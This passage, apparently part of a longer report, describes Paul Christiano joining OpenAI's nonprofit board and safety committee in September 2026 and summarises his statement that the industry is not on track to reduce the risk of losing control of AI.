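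Christiano, by contrast, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and serves on the committee that oversees safety and security. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk, and he asks others to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.
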